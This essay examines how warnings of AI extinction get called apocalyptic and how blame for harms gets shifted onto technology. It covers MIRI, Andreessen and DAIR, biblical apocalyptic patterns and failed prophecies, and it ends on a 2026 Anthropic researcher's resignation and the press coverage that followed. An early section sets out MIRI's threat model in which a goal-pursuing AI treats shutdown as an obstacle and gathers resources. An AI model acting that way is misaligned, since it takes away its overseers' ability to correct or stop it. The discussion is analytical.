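# Apocalyptic Framings of Artificial Intelligence and the Scapegoating of Technology

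## What counts as an apocalyptic framing, and what counts as a scapegoat

An apocalyptic framing of artificial intelligence (AI) presents the technology as a total and final break in history that is coming soon and will end in either the destruction of humanity or a transformed world. Scapegoating a technology means blaming it for more than its share of a harm, so that others who are responsible get less of the blame. People use both terms mostly as accusations. Those who warn that AI could kill everyone are accused of preaching a secular end of the world, and those who blame AI for lost jobs or bad decisions are accused of picking an easy target. People were making both accusations years before the public alarm of September 2026. Either can be right or wrong in a given case, because a warning that sounds religious may still be true and a faulty machine may be the main cause of a harm.

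### The vocabulary of AI risk

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades, defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic and military ones. MIRI's researchers expect AI to reach superintelligence soon after it reaches human level. Computers have tended to overtake people soon after matching them, as in the board game Go, and an AI system that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement.

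Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off an AI system. The worry does not depend on the system hating anyone. MIRI illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings but still plays to win and adjusts its plans to whatever its opponent does. A system pursuing a long-term goal will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gathers more resources, so a person trying to switch it off is an obstacle. People disagree about whether the systems that companies actually build will pursue goals this persistently. MIRI's researchers think they will "as a strong default". They point to the commercial demand for AI that can finish long tasks, but their deeper reason is that they consider solving problems over a long time horizon essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. To finish a long task in an unpredictable world,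 a system has to keep returning to its target when plans fail.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which includes survival under a tyranny that nobody can ever end. Losing control of an AI system is not necessarily existential. MIRI gives the example of AI systems that get stuck in loops with each other and slow down the internet, where a temporary shutdown would be enough to fix the problem.

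The best-known public statement of the worry is one sentence long. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might make it easier. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 90% could both sign it. The press release's headline was less carefully worded. It put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories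 only asked governments to give the two a similar priority.

### Content and framing

A claim's content is what may happen, how likely it is, by when and under what conditions. Its framing is the way the speaker presents that content. The marks of an apocalyptic framing are imminence, totality, finality and a division of people into the saved and the lost. Here is one claim in plain form, with a figure that Hinton has given, as MIRI quotes him:

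> There is a one-in-ten chance that AI causes human extinction within the next twenty years.

And here is the same claim with the framing:

> The last days have begun. There is a one in ten chance that within twenty years the machines will sweep away every man, woman and child. Nothing will follow, and the few who are awake will have warned the sleepers in vain.

The event, the odds and the period are identical, so any evidence against one sentence is equally good evidence against the other.

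Totality and finality are harder to separate from a plain extinction warning than the other marks of apocalyptic framing. Human extinction takes everyone and nothing human follows it, so a plain warning already contains both ideas, and ornate language only dwells on them. A critic who used the marks as a checklist would label every extinction warning apocalyptic, including one about an asteroid. The informative marks are the sense that the end has already begun and the sorting of people into the awake and the asleep. Certainty is also informative, since speakers who adopt this register tend to leave out probabilities.

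MIRI's text contains both a qualified and an unqualified version of its claim. Early on, its researchers write that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and their research leadership puts the probability above 90% in the absence of an aggressive policy response. Later they write, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The short version drops the word "expected" and the condition about methods, although the surrounding paragraphs restore the condition. An objection to the slogan alone does not address the argument for the 90% figure. The text also lacks one mark of an apocalyptic framing, since nobody is saved, whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

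The apocalyptic framing also has a hopeful version. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes it as the dream that technology will repair a broken world, extend life and free the mind from the body. The religious sources of this pattern are easy to recognize.

Apocalypticism is the habit of expecting a final break and reading present events as signs of it. Critics who call warnings about AI apocalyptic don't always say whether they object to this outlook or to the claim itself. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, James A. Lewis calls the warnings nonsense and compares them to earlier predictions of disaster that didn't come true. A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the earth couldn't sustain four billion people. It now has eight billion. The comparison supports a reasonable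 argument that if most forecasts of catastrophe fail, a new one deserves a low starting probability. The argument is weaker for extinction than for famine, because nobody would survive to record a correct extinction forecast.

Lewis then writes that the warners are wrong and turns from whether their warnings are true to why they make them. He points to the memory of nuclear weapons, lost faith in institutions and the competition for attention. All of that could be accurate without bearing on whether people could control a superintelligent system. The nuclear example also fits his account poorly, because he grants that nuclear war did pose an existential threat, which means that people told apocalyptic stories about a real hazard.

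Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI development to speed up, makes the same charge more rudely. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he placed AI "doomers" in "apocalypse cults". The essay it was covering, published by his firm a16z, divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms from the politics of Prohibition for sincere reformers and for those who profit from the ban. But he adds that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. That is a better standard than Lewis's, whoever turns out to be right.

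### What makes a scapegoat

The word "scapegoat" comes from a ritual in Leviticus 16 for Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement. The high priest cast lots between two goats and sacrificed one. He laid both hands on the other's head, confessed over it all the sins of the people of Israel, and had someone lead it away into the wilderness. William Tyndale's 1530 English translation rendered the Hebrew as the goat that escapes. The modern word has lost the ritual's open admission that the sins were the people's, which let them use the goat without believing it had done anything.

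The French scholar René Girard (1923–2015) argued that scapegoating depends on belief in the victim's guilt. He held that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they end up wanting the same things and become rivals. The rivalry spreads by imitation until it threatens the whole community. The fighting stops when everyone turns on a single victim. The victim need not be guilty, because agreement is enough, and the calm that follows looks like proof that the crowd was right. Girard traced religion and much of culture to this mechanism. That claim is sweeping and hard to test, and the theory applies only loosely to machines because its victims are people. Still, it suggests looking for parties who would otherwise blame each other but who all blame the same outsider.

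A technology is a scapegoat when it is blamed for more of a harm than it caused and someone else is blamed less as a result. Both conditions are necessary, because under a looser definition nearly any complaint about technology could count as scapegoating.

Suppose a bank's scoring program rejects loan applicants who should have qualified, but managers chose the cut-off and ignored staff who complained. If the bank announces that "the algorithm" made an error and nobody questions the managers, both conditions for scapegoating hold. If the program instead had a hidden fault that no one at the bank could have found, blaming it is not scapegoating, because the program really was the cause and the managers deserve less blame. A customer who blames AI for a delay caused by a storm is also not scapegoating, only mistaken, because no guilty party escapes blame. Causal shares can seldom be quantified,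 so it is usually easier to check whether blame has shifted by asking who no longer has to answer for the harm once the machine is blamed.

A machine that causes harm cannot answer for it, which complicates the test. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group critical of the AI industry, insists that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders" and that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaces it (DAIR, 2023). This goes too far if it means that nobody should ever name a product as the cause of a harm, because an accident investigator has to establish that the brakes failed before asking who made them badly. But it seems right as a rule about who should pay for the harm and who should change what they do.

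### Three camps and their accusations

Much of the public argument is between three camps. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one programmatic text from each. MIRI's text represents the people who warn of existential risk, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* represents critical AI scholars, who study the harms AI systems do now. The paper examines each text for the future its writers want, the winners and losers they expect, the role they give to science, and the room they leave for human choice.

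The existential-risk camp fears extinction and blames people for the danger. MIRI's researchers don't attribute malice to a superintelligence; they compare it to builders who ignore the crabgrass on a construction site. They blame AI companies, whose safety work they say often looks like a fig leaf against regulation, and a research community they consider unserious. Their main example is OpenAI, which announced a team for controlling superintelligent AI in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later amid resignations. They want a worldwide halt and, before that, an "off switch", meaning the hardware tracking, monitored sites and chain of command that a shutdown would require. Even if these views are badly mistaken, they do not scapegoat a technology, because they blame the people developing it.

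Accelerationists fear stagnation. Andreessen's manifesto calls AI a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illness and stop pandemics. Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in its 5,200 words. Andreessen blames a set of ideas that he regards as a six-decade campaign against technology. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* lists existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and risk management among them. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also calls slowing AI down "a form of murder", which implies that some people are guilty of it. The manifesto separates the saved from the lost more sharply than MIRI's text does, although it describes continuing growth rather than a last day. The two conditions for scapegoating apply to Andreessen as well, because critics of a technology can be blamed for stagnation that had other causes.

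Critical scholars worry about the harms AI is already causing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. DAIR agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but attacked the rest of the letter for ignoring exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands. An article in Scientific American adds wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care to these harms, and contrasts them with "end-of-days hype". Like MIRI, these critics accuse the companies, but they also accuse people who warn of extinction of drawing attention away from what the companies are doing now. Andreessen and DAIR therefore both charge those people with apocalypticism, but for nearly opposite reasons. Andreessen thinks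 their warnings will strangle the industry, and DAIR thinks the warnings exaggerate what its products can do.

Despite these differences, Oldenburg and Papyshev find one structure in the three texts. Each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt that camp's own remedy at a critical juncture, whether the remedy is a global halt, free markets or grassroots organising. They call this framing deterministic, and find it in MIRI as impending doom, in Andreessen as the inevitable success of markets, and in DAIR as entrenched inequality. Their use of the term is broader than technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, with human choice secondary. On their reading, Andreessen rejects that view in theory. At least MIRI and Andreessen do present their own remedy as the only one, but "determinism" seems the wrong word for this, because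 a forecast of the form "this will happen unless we act" assumes that acting works. MIRI's last section argues at length that a strong enough policy can avert catastrophe. Oldenburg and Papyshev have to infer the framing in DAIR's case, because its *Research Philosophy* consists largely of working rules, such as paying community collaborators for their part in research. DAIR's 2023 reply to the open letter also denied outright that the AI race was a "preordained path".

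One text per camp can show that a way of arguing exists and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is. MIRI and Hinton belong to the same camp, yet MIRI's figure is 90% and Hinton's is one in ten. The type of text also matters, since a manifesto will sound more prophetic than a set of research rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and say they have not traced how such stories reach policymakers.

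Oldenburg and Papyshev propose treating worst-case scenarios as hypotheses and regulating by learning from observed harm, much as nuclear regulators revised their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They also recognize a difficulty, which is that regulators survived those accidents and could learn from them, while MIRI holds that the methods for controlling a superintelligence must work on the first critical try. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and they leave open whether that will last. Finality is therefore a claim about the world here, not just a feature of style, and a critic who dismisses it as apocalyptic language has not addressed the disagreement.

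Two questions remain, and they call for different evidence. When is calling a warning apocalyptic a good objection to it, rather than a comment on its tone? And when is it a mistake to blame a technology, given that technologies do sometimes cause the harm they are blamed for?

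## The religious pattern in stories of AI doom and salvation

To call a warning apocalyptic is to compare it with a kind of religious writing that Jews and early Christians produced from about the third century BCE to the second century CE. The Greek word *apokalypsis* means an unveiling. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) uses the biblical scholar John Collins's definition, in which a divine source reveals something to a human being, usually within a story and often in symbols. The revelation may be that God will transform the world or judge the wicked. Daniel and Revelation are the best-known examples of such writing.

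These writers addressed people in trouble. Parts of Daniel date from a Greek king's persecution of the Jews, and 4 Ezra, which most Bibles leave out, dates from the decades after Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. For readers in that position, the end of the present order was good news, and it also promised revenge. Douglas, in *Revenge Is a Genre Best Served Old*, counts vindication, resentment and the wish to see one's enemies destroyed among the genre's main emotions. In modern usage, an apocalypse is just a very large disaster, without the new world that was supposed to follow it.

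### Salvation by computer

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that the older meaning survives in popular books about robots. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) breaks early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism into three elements: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly one to replace it, and expect to receive purified bodies fit for living there. Geraci finds all three in the work of authors such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

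For Moravec, the source of alienation is biology. Human brains learn slowly, and most of what they learn is lost when the body dies. The heavenly world comes from computer hardware, which Moravec and Kurzweil both expect to improve exponentially until machines match human minds and, soon afterwards, far surpass them. Intelligence then spreads through space, which Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil describes as the universe "waking up". The new bodies are machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that would simulate a patient's brain one layer at a time, removing the tissue as the simulation took over, until the person was running on a computer and the skull was empty. A mind in that form would be immortal because it could be copied without limit. Kurzweil's heaven is more sociable, and he has predicted that merging with machines will make people funnier,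 more musical and sexier.

The order of events matches too. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a period of upheaval is a necessary step towards paradise in these stories, as it is in many Jewish and Christian texts about the last days.

The match with religion seems closest in the promise of new bodies. Many political programmes promise a better world, but few promise that their supporters will be physically remade to live in it. The match is weaker than it looks on how history ends. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, by Ben Jones, recounts the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg's distinction between religious teaching about the end, in which something breaks into history from outside, and belief in progress, which extends something already at work in the present. Kurzweil extends a curve of improving hardware, so by Blumenberg's standard he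 is a believer in progress, though an unusually ambitious one. Jones acknowledges that other scholars reject the distinction, and the future Kurzweil predicts does look very much like heaven.

### From salvation to destruction

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is just as cheerful as *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but much of the conversation around him has darkened. Lagerkvist and her co-authors, who work on media, the Hebrew Bible and the philosophy of technology, examined posts, books, interviews and news stories involving people they call AI prophets, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. They argue that these speakers draw on "prophetic memory", a set of biblical templates that people in a culture shaped by the Bible reproduce without intending to or noticing.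 They compare Harari's warning that AI could put out the light of consciousness and leave the universe dark to Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. They also find hope in both, because a biblical prophet's presence meant that God still cared what the people did, and Harari assumes in his warning that humans can still keep control.

The comparison with Harari is good, but their claim that optimists are now aberrations is harder to accept. They say they searched for material that combined AI with apocalypse, doomsday and end times, and such a search will find few optimists. Altman, one of their main examples, wrote in 2022 that technology could cure all human diseases and colonise space, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He and many others in the industry seem to hold both views at once.

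Some of the religious framing comes from onlookers. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whom Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, has observed that religious language "runs wild" among AI enthusiasts and in media reports about them. In 2024 Yudkowsky told a Guardian journalist that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". The journalist then told readers to think of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

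Roko's Basilisk, a famous argument from inside the community, shows how closely stories of AI doom can resemble religious ones. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued that a future superintelligence devoted to ending suffering might have a reason to punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It could punish even the dead by simulating them. Readers named the argument after the member's username and a monster that kills with a look, because merely learning of it supposedly put a person at risk. Some were badly frightened. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned the topic, which made it famous. Other members said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school. The hopeful version of the AI story also reflects anxiety, since people who long to leave their bodies behind are usually unhappy that those bodies will die.

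Extinction warnings contain very little of Geraci's pattern. A writer who fears extinction is mostly trying to protect the present world, does not want the one that would replace it, and expects human bodies to be destroyed. The warnings share only the pattern's expectation of a sudden and final break. So when critics describe Kurzweil and MIRI with the same adjective, they identify a real but rather small similarity. Evidence that Kurzweil's hopes are religious in origin is not necessarily evidence that MIRI's fears are too.

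Warnings about AI better fit a script that Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds in talk about both AI and climate change, in which catastrophe is inevitable and yet people can avoid it by acting now. The script treats the present as a moral test, and it is effective at directing money and political attention. Rayner, in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, finds similar moral demands in prophecies of doom generally, including modern ones that claim a scientific basis. Such prophecies demand that people either reform in time or be ready to set up a better order once the old one is gone.

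A catastrophe can be called "inevitable yet avoidable" without contradiction if the phrase means that it will come unless people act. Jonah's prophecy in the Bible has the same unstated condition. He announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent, the city survives, and Jonah is furious because he now looks like a false prophet.

Mascareño thinks the script oversimplifies complicated causes, crowds out other possible futures and encourages responses that are closer to ritual than to explanation. Readers can check whether a particular response is like this by asking how it is supposed to prevent the harm. For MIRI's proposal to track AI hardware and monitor the sites that house it, there is an explanation, whether or not the plan would work, because nobody can train a very large system without a great many chips. The explanation of how a public declaration of concern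 would prevent harm is much weaker.

### Time, evil and authority

In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), the communication scholar Stephen O'Leary asks why sensible people find arguments about the end of the world convincing. He studies how these arguments persuade, without assuming that believers are irrational. In his theory, as Reilly (2001) describes it in a review in *The Long View*, a speaker has to deal with three topics: evil, time and authority. The audience already knows that the world contains evil and wants to know why God allows it. The speaker answers with a claim about time, that God won't allow it for much longer and the final accounting will make sense of all the suffering. The speaker then needs an authority to show how anyone could know this. The three topics support one another. If the end is near, things should be getting worse, so every new evil confirms the date, and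 every confirmation adds to the authority of whoever worked it out.

O'Leary's main example is William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York who took the 2,300 days in Daniel 8:14 to mean years. Counting forward from a Persian king's decree in 457 BCE, he concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. His authority rested on arithmetic that anyone with a Bible could check. Respectable ministers joined him, and the movement eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Christ did not return that day, and followers of the movement call this the Great Disappointment.

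O'Leary (1997) thought the same habits of argument extended well beyond religion. In *Apocalyptic Argument and the Anticipation of Catastrophe*, he applied the model to a widely publicised forecast that an earthquake would strike the New Madrid area of Missouri in December 1990. People across the Midwest panicked. He concluded that prophecy and prediction have more in common than the sociologist Daniel Bell had allowed, and that both influence audiences through hope, fear and excitement about the future.

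AI fits most of the scheme easily. Time is the question of how soon, which people in the field argue about constantly. Authority comes from technical knowledge, prizes and charts of past progress, and the charts play something like the role of Miller's sums. Evil is harder to fit. The superintelligence MIRI describes is indifferent to people rather than wicked, so a speaker who needs a villain has to look among humans.

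The topic of evil connects apocalypse to scapegoating. O'Leary borrows the critic Kenneth Burke's idea that people can put the same events in a tragic or a comic frame. In a tragedy, some characters are guilty, sin is punished, and nobody can prevent the catastrophe, so a speaker who uses this frame needs a culprit. In a comedy, in this technical sense, the characters are foolish or mistaken, and things come right once they understand their error. A speaker who uses the comic frame therefore needs someone to find the mistake and fix it.

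People can move from one frame to the other. In *Ends and Means*, a more critical review of the book, Berger highlights O'Leary's finding that Miller was most popular among people who had worked for reforms such as temperance and the abolition of slavery. These reformers first blamed America's evils on ignorance and apathy, but after the reforms stalled, they came to think that the causes lay much deeper, in the nature of the cosmos. The same could happen to someone who has spent years asking AI companies for better safety work.

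Berger mainly criticizes O'Leary for leaving out desire. Miller's followers longed for the end, and Miller wrote about it in a kind of ecstasy, which an argument about evil and time doesn't explain. Considering desire also helps distinguish people in the AI debate whom the other tests group together. Moravec looks forward to a world in which machines have succeeded biological humans, while the signatories of the extinction statement were asking governments to help prevent the end. Berger adds that apocalyptic thinking usually arises among people who feel powerless, and that people in power have little reason to want the world to collapse. Musk and Altman hardly fit the description of people who feel powerless, which is one reason to be careful about explaining their statements by analogy with persecuted sects.

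O'Leary prefers the comic frame, which sounds more sensible, but Desilet and Appel (2011), in *Choosing a Rhetoric of the Enemy*, point out a weakness in Burke's version. Seeing one's own faults as well as an opponent's moderates aggression but also seems to remove the grounds for condemning real wrongdoing. If a company releases a system after its own engineers warned that it was dangerous, calling the result an error is both generous and inaccurate. Sometimes there is a culprit, and a tragic frame leads to scapegoating only when the speaker picks one who is less to blame than the story requires.

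Peter Thiel, a billionaire who invests in AI, gave the most literal example. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules before the end of the world. According to recordings that reached the press, Thiel thinks such a figure would gain power today by talking endlessly about catastrophe and promising safety from it. He suggested that people in earlier centuries would have pictured the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that now it would be someone who wants to stop science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

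Thiel's account includes all of O'Leary's topics, with scripture as the authority, and its frame is tragic. It treats the people who warn about disaster as the disaster itself. Thiel admires Girard, the theorist of scapegoating, so he almost certainly knows what it means to single out an enemy in this way.

Part of Thiel's argument is reasonable. Any body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would need powers of surveillance and enforcement that a tyrant could later use, and permanent tyranny is an existential risk on the usual definition. People who want a worldwide halt should explain how they would limit those powers. But that explanation can only persuade an opponent who thinks they are mistaken. Thiel casts them as servants of the Antichrist, so any assurance they give looks like deception. This also makes them scapegoats, because it shifts attention and blame away from the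 companies building AI, some of which Thiel has a financial interest in.

### What a resemblance can prove

The objection from resemblance is usually that a claim about AI sounds like the Book of Revelation and so need not be taken seriously. The critic infers from the resemblance that religion influenced the claim, and from the influence that the claim is false.

Jones disputes the first inference. A text influenced by a religious tradition will probably contain similar images, but similar images don't prove the influence, just as a wet driveway doesn't prove that it has rained, since someone may have left a sprinkler on. His best example is an October 2001 speech in which President George W. Bush predicted that terrorists would burrow deeper into caves. Two scholars heard an allusion to Revelation, where the kings of the earth hide in caves from the wrath of God. Bush may have intended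 one, but the Taliban really were hiding in caves. People have always had wars and plagues to describe, and they can describe them without drawing on religion. Jones recommends claiming an influence only where a secular thinker explicitly mentions apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas.

By that standard, the case for prophetic memory is weak. Lagerkvist and her co-authors state that none of their subjects explicitly connects himself with the biblical tradition, and they regard the influence as powerful partly because it is invisible. Some of their evidence would fit almost anyone. They read Altman's "I think" and "we'll see in the coming years" as the language of a biblical seer, though they admit that the phrase is commonplace and argue that what matters is who is speaking. When Harari denies being a prophet, they recall that Amos denied it too. If making prophecies and denying being a prophet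 both count as signs of prophecy, it is hard to see what evidence could count against their claim. Thiel, however, passes Jones's test easily because he quotes the texts.

Even if the influence is real, the second inference fails, because the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Minakov, in *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, finds one "apocalyptic syntax" in AI researchers, a Texan preacher and climate scientists, all of whom describe an age that is ending and a point of no return. He may well be right about the syntax, but studying it wouldn't reveal that the climate scientists have temperature records and the preacher doesn't. Jones, following Blumenberg and the political theorist Judith Shklar, thinks critics often use the word "apocalyptic" to make a view they dislike look bizarre by association.

 

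The resemblance has some value as evidence. Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, argues that people who think in these patterns tend to overestimate some catastrophic risks, underestimate others, and become fatalistic about prevention. Knowing this helps to separate a grounded assessment from the cultural assumptions that come with it. The most suspicious part of the pattern in AI stories is probably the choice between paradise and extinction. A story with only two endings is easy to remember, but it leaves out many dull or mixed outcomes in which AI does some good and a lot of damage and history goes on. A forecaster who never mentions those outcomes should explain why.

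### The record of failed prophecies

A better objection is that people have predicted the end many times and have been wrong every time, so they are probably wrong now. The Hebrew Bible itself treats a failed prediction as one mark of a false prophet. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists modern predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilisation, and places the fear of AI at the end of the list. Lewis's comparison with the famine forecasts of the 1960s is an argument of the same kind.

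That is a sound starting point for anyone who knows nothing else about the prediction. But people usually know more, and the answer depends on which earlier cases they compare it with. Miller and the famine forecasters made different kinds of mistake. Miller relied on a reading of Daniel, while the forecasters had real data but underestimated how much food farmers would learn to grow. Those who feared nuclear war were talking about weapons that existed, and they may not have been mistaken at all.

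The record is also biased when the prediction is human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Every generation that looks back will find that all earlier predictions of extinction failed, whether the danger was tiny or large. This doesn't excuse Miller's failed prediction, because many people would have witnessed the Second Coming.

Survival is some evidence of safety, although defenders of extinction warnings sometimes conclude that the record provides no evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh such evidence when only survivors can assess it.

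The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the exposure. Suppose the annual chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war has been either 0.1% or 1%. The chance of getting through eighty years without one is 0.999^80, or about 92%, in the first case and 0.99^80, or about 45%, in the second. Eighty years without such a war therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one. There has not yet been any exposure to AI systems more capable than those that exist now.

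Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* makes a related point using the history of physics. People once had solid evidence that nuclear chain reactions would fizzle out, but it applied to materials in their natural state. Engineers then introduced moderators, which slow neutrons so that they split more atoms, and made plutonium. Sandberg argues that evidence from known conditions supports a conclusion about new ones only if nobody can change the conditions, if the result extends smoothly beyond them, or if the impossibility is actually relevant to the risk. He thinks many arguments that AI will stay safe because it is unreliable fail in the same way. A long run of harmless machines is therefore weak evidence about a very different machine, though this doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

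Nuclear weapons are also the clearest case of apocalyptic language attached to a real hazard. As Reilly observes in his account of O'Leary, even people with no religion could believe in an apocalypse once the atomic bomb existed. The foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes the whole Western world as at great hazard throughout the Cold War, because the superpowers could have stumbled towards "Armageddon" by muddle and miscalculation. "Armageddon" comes from Revelation, but muddle and miscalculation are causes that a historian can investigate, and they belong to O'Leary's comic frame. The analogy with AI is limited because everyone knew after 1945 that the bomb worked, whereas superintelligence is hypothetical. The nuclear case proves that apocalyptic rhetoric can accompany a real danger, but it doesn't establish whether this is true of AI.

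The New Madrid forecast is a smaller example of the same thing. The earthquake predicted for December 1990 did not happen, which discredited the method used to choose the date. But the fault is still there, and it produced very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, so anyone in Missouri who concluded from the false alarm that the ground was safe was mistaken.

A warning is worth little if no evidence could count against it, and the objection from failed prophecy is strongest against warnings of this kind. The way people treat their dates is a good guide to whether they would accept such evidence. After October 1844 the core of Miller's movement decided that the calculation had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check it. Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* was a huge seller in the 1970s, took a biblical generation to be about forty years,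 added it to the founding of Israel in 1948, and suggested 1988. He had been tentative enough to survive the disappointment, since vagueness unfortunately helps a prophecy last. Reilly reports that Miller and his colleagues invited criticism and answered it in print, which Lindsey never did, and that Miller's movement collapsed within little more than a decade, while the revival that Lindsey belonged to was still going after thirty years.

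A forecaster can have good reason to change a predicted date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has an apocalyptic image on its cover, a clock whose hands stand closer to midnight the more dangerous the editors judge the world to be, but the editors move the hands in both directions. When the Cold War ended, they moved them back to seventeen minutes to midnight because the danger had fallen. A forecaster who changes a date ought to be able to point to a comparable reason, such as a new measurement or an assumption that turned out to be wrong, and ought sometimes to move the date in the unwelcome direction. Forecasters also need evidence if they claim, as in the story of Jonah, that a disaster failed to arrive because people heeded the warning. The claim is sometimes true, but any false prophet can make it, so whoever makes it has to show that the precautions made the difference.

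Yudkowsky's 2024 forecast of about five years can be judged by this standard. He added that humanity's remaining time "could be two years, could be 10". Two years have passed, but the range runs to 2034, so nothing has refuted him yet. If he still says in 2034 that five years remain, and hasn't explained what he got wrong, the comparison with Lindsey will be fair.

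## How warnings of extinction reach the public, and who gains from them

Yudkowsky had been making forecasts of that kind for years, mostly to people who already followed the subject. In September 2026 a far larger public heard one from Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old British mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. On 8 September he resigned and explained why on the social network X. Within days the heads of rival AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Ten weeks later Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history. This sequence of events closely fits the view that warnings of doom are a sales pitch.

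### From a resignation to a share sale

Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The next morning, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported replies from two people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks was writing in a personal capacity, according to a note reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

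Coxon's warning covered the period to about 2030, and Hubinger's the period to 2036. VandeHei and Allen merged them in their opening sentence, which has all three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* made the opposite mistake and attributed Hubinger's ten-year period to Coxon. The qualifications were also reported less prominently than the warnings of extinction. Hubinger had written that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that remark under a headline about AI killing everyone by 2030. None of these outlets hid the conditions,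 but VandeHei and Allen waited until the very end to say plainly that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat.

Some of the apocalyptic framing was Coxon's own. In later interviews he brought the date forward, telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic talked about an "endgame" and "crunch time for humanity". If he quoted them accurately, the sense that the end has already begun came from people at the company rather than from journalists.

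Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views by the following evening, although a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile in Hindustan Times, reports that Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They amplified what he wrote, as did researchers at nonprofits that had warned of catastrophe for years. Some of those nonprofits get money from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing AI disaster as one of its main causes. AI enthusiasts therefore called the resignation part of a coordinated plot. The profile supports the claim that campaigners coordinated the publicity, which is normal for campaigners, but not that they arranged the resignation.

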